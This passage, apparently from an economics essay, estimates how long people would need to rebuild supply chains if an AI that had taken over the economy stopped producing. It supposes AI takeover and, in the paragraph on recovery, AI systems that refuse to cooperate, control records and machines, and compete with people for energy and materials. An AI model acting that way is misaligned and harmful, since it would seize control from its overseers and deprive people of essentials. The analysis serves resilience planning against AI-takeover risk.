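Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine an advanced AI that stops working after taking over the economy. By then, robot factories and specialised computers that only the AI can operate or maintain have replaced machines made by people. People have to rebuild with their own labour and might fall back to a primitive level of technology amid violent conflict. Growiec and Prettner do not estimate how long rebuilding would take.

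In the table, production stops completely, people hold six months' stock, and the three supplier tiers have to restart in sequence, which takes two years each, or six in total. If people cut their use to a quarter of normal, the stock would last two years, leaving them four years short. To get through all six years on that ration, they would need a stock equal to 18 months of normal use. People can do without new phones for six years, but not without food or many medicines, which are also harder to store.

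Six years is probably too optimistic, because that estimate depends on the supply chain having a first tier that can start by itself. Steelworks need machine parts, machine shops need steel, and both need electricity. People would have to begin with whatever working equipment they could understand, so old, simple plants could be valuable. The Scranton shell factory, for example, might be easier to restart than a modern plant run by robots.

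Factories in other countries would help too, if people still ran them. The United States turned to Finland for icebreakers and buys its TNT abroad. Those options would disappear only if AI-run suppliers displaced people almost everywhere.

Recovery would also depend heavily on why the AI had stopped supplying people. If its owner had failed or a foreign government had cut off access, people could at least enter the plants and study the records. AI systems that were still running but would not cooperate might control the records and machines, and compete with people for energy and materials. The dispute at Mesquite is a weak precedent, because General Dynamics could replace the Turkish equipment with another supplier's machines. No past restart involved an obstructive producer that also controlled the alternatives, so we can't estimate the chances of success from past cases.

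### Matching the old cost and volume

Making an acceptable product again is much easier than making it as cheaply as before and in the same quantity, as the new makers of instant film and plutonium-238 found.

The gap between what people could produce and what the economy used could be much wider after AI-run production. Growiec and Prettner suggest that an economy run by AI might grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, output increases more than tenfold in nine years. If people then restored production only to its level when AI took over, they would supply less than a tenth of what the economy had come to use. That might be enough for spare parts and emergencies, but not for the ordinary life people had become used to.

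Higher costs would be a problem even if the AI-run suppliers were still available, since most customers would prefer to buy from them. Human production would then need a subsidy or a legal requirement to survive. A small warm line might be affordable. If people made 5 per cent of a product at three times the cost of the AI-run supplier, the average cost would rise by only 10 per cent:

$$0.95\times1+0.05\times3=1.10$$

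Such a line would keep some people in practice, but it would have to grow 20-fold to replace the AI-run supplier. If its output doubled every two years, as PAC-3 MSE missile production did from 2022 to 2024, this would take almost nine years. The line's suppliers would also have to employ people who could do the work. Otherwise it could end up like the Stinger line, which kept running after manufacturers had stopped making some of the missile's parts.
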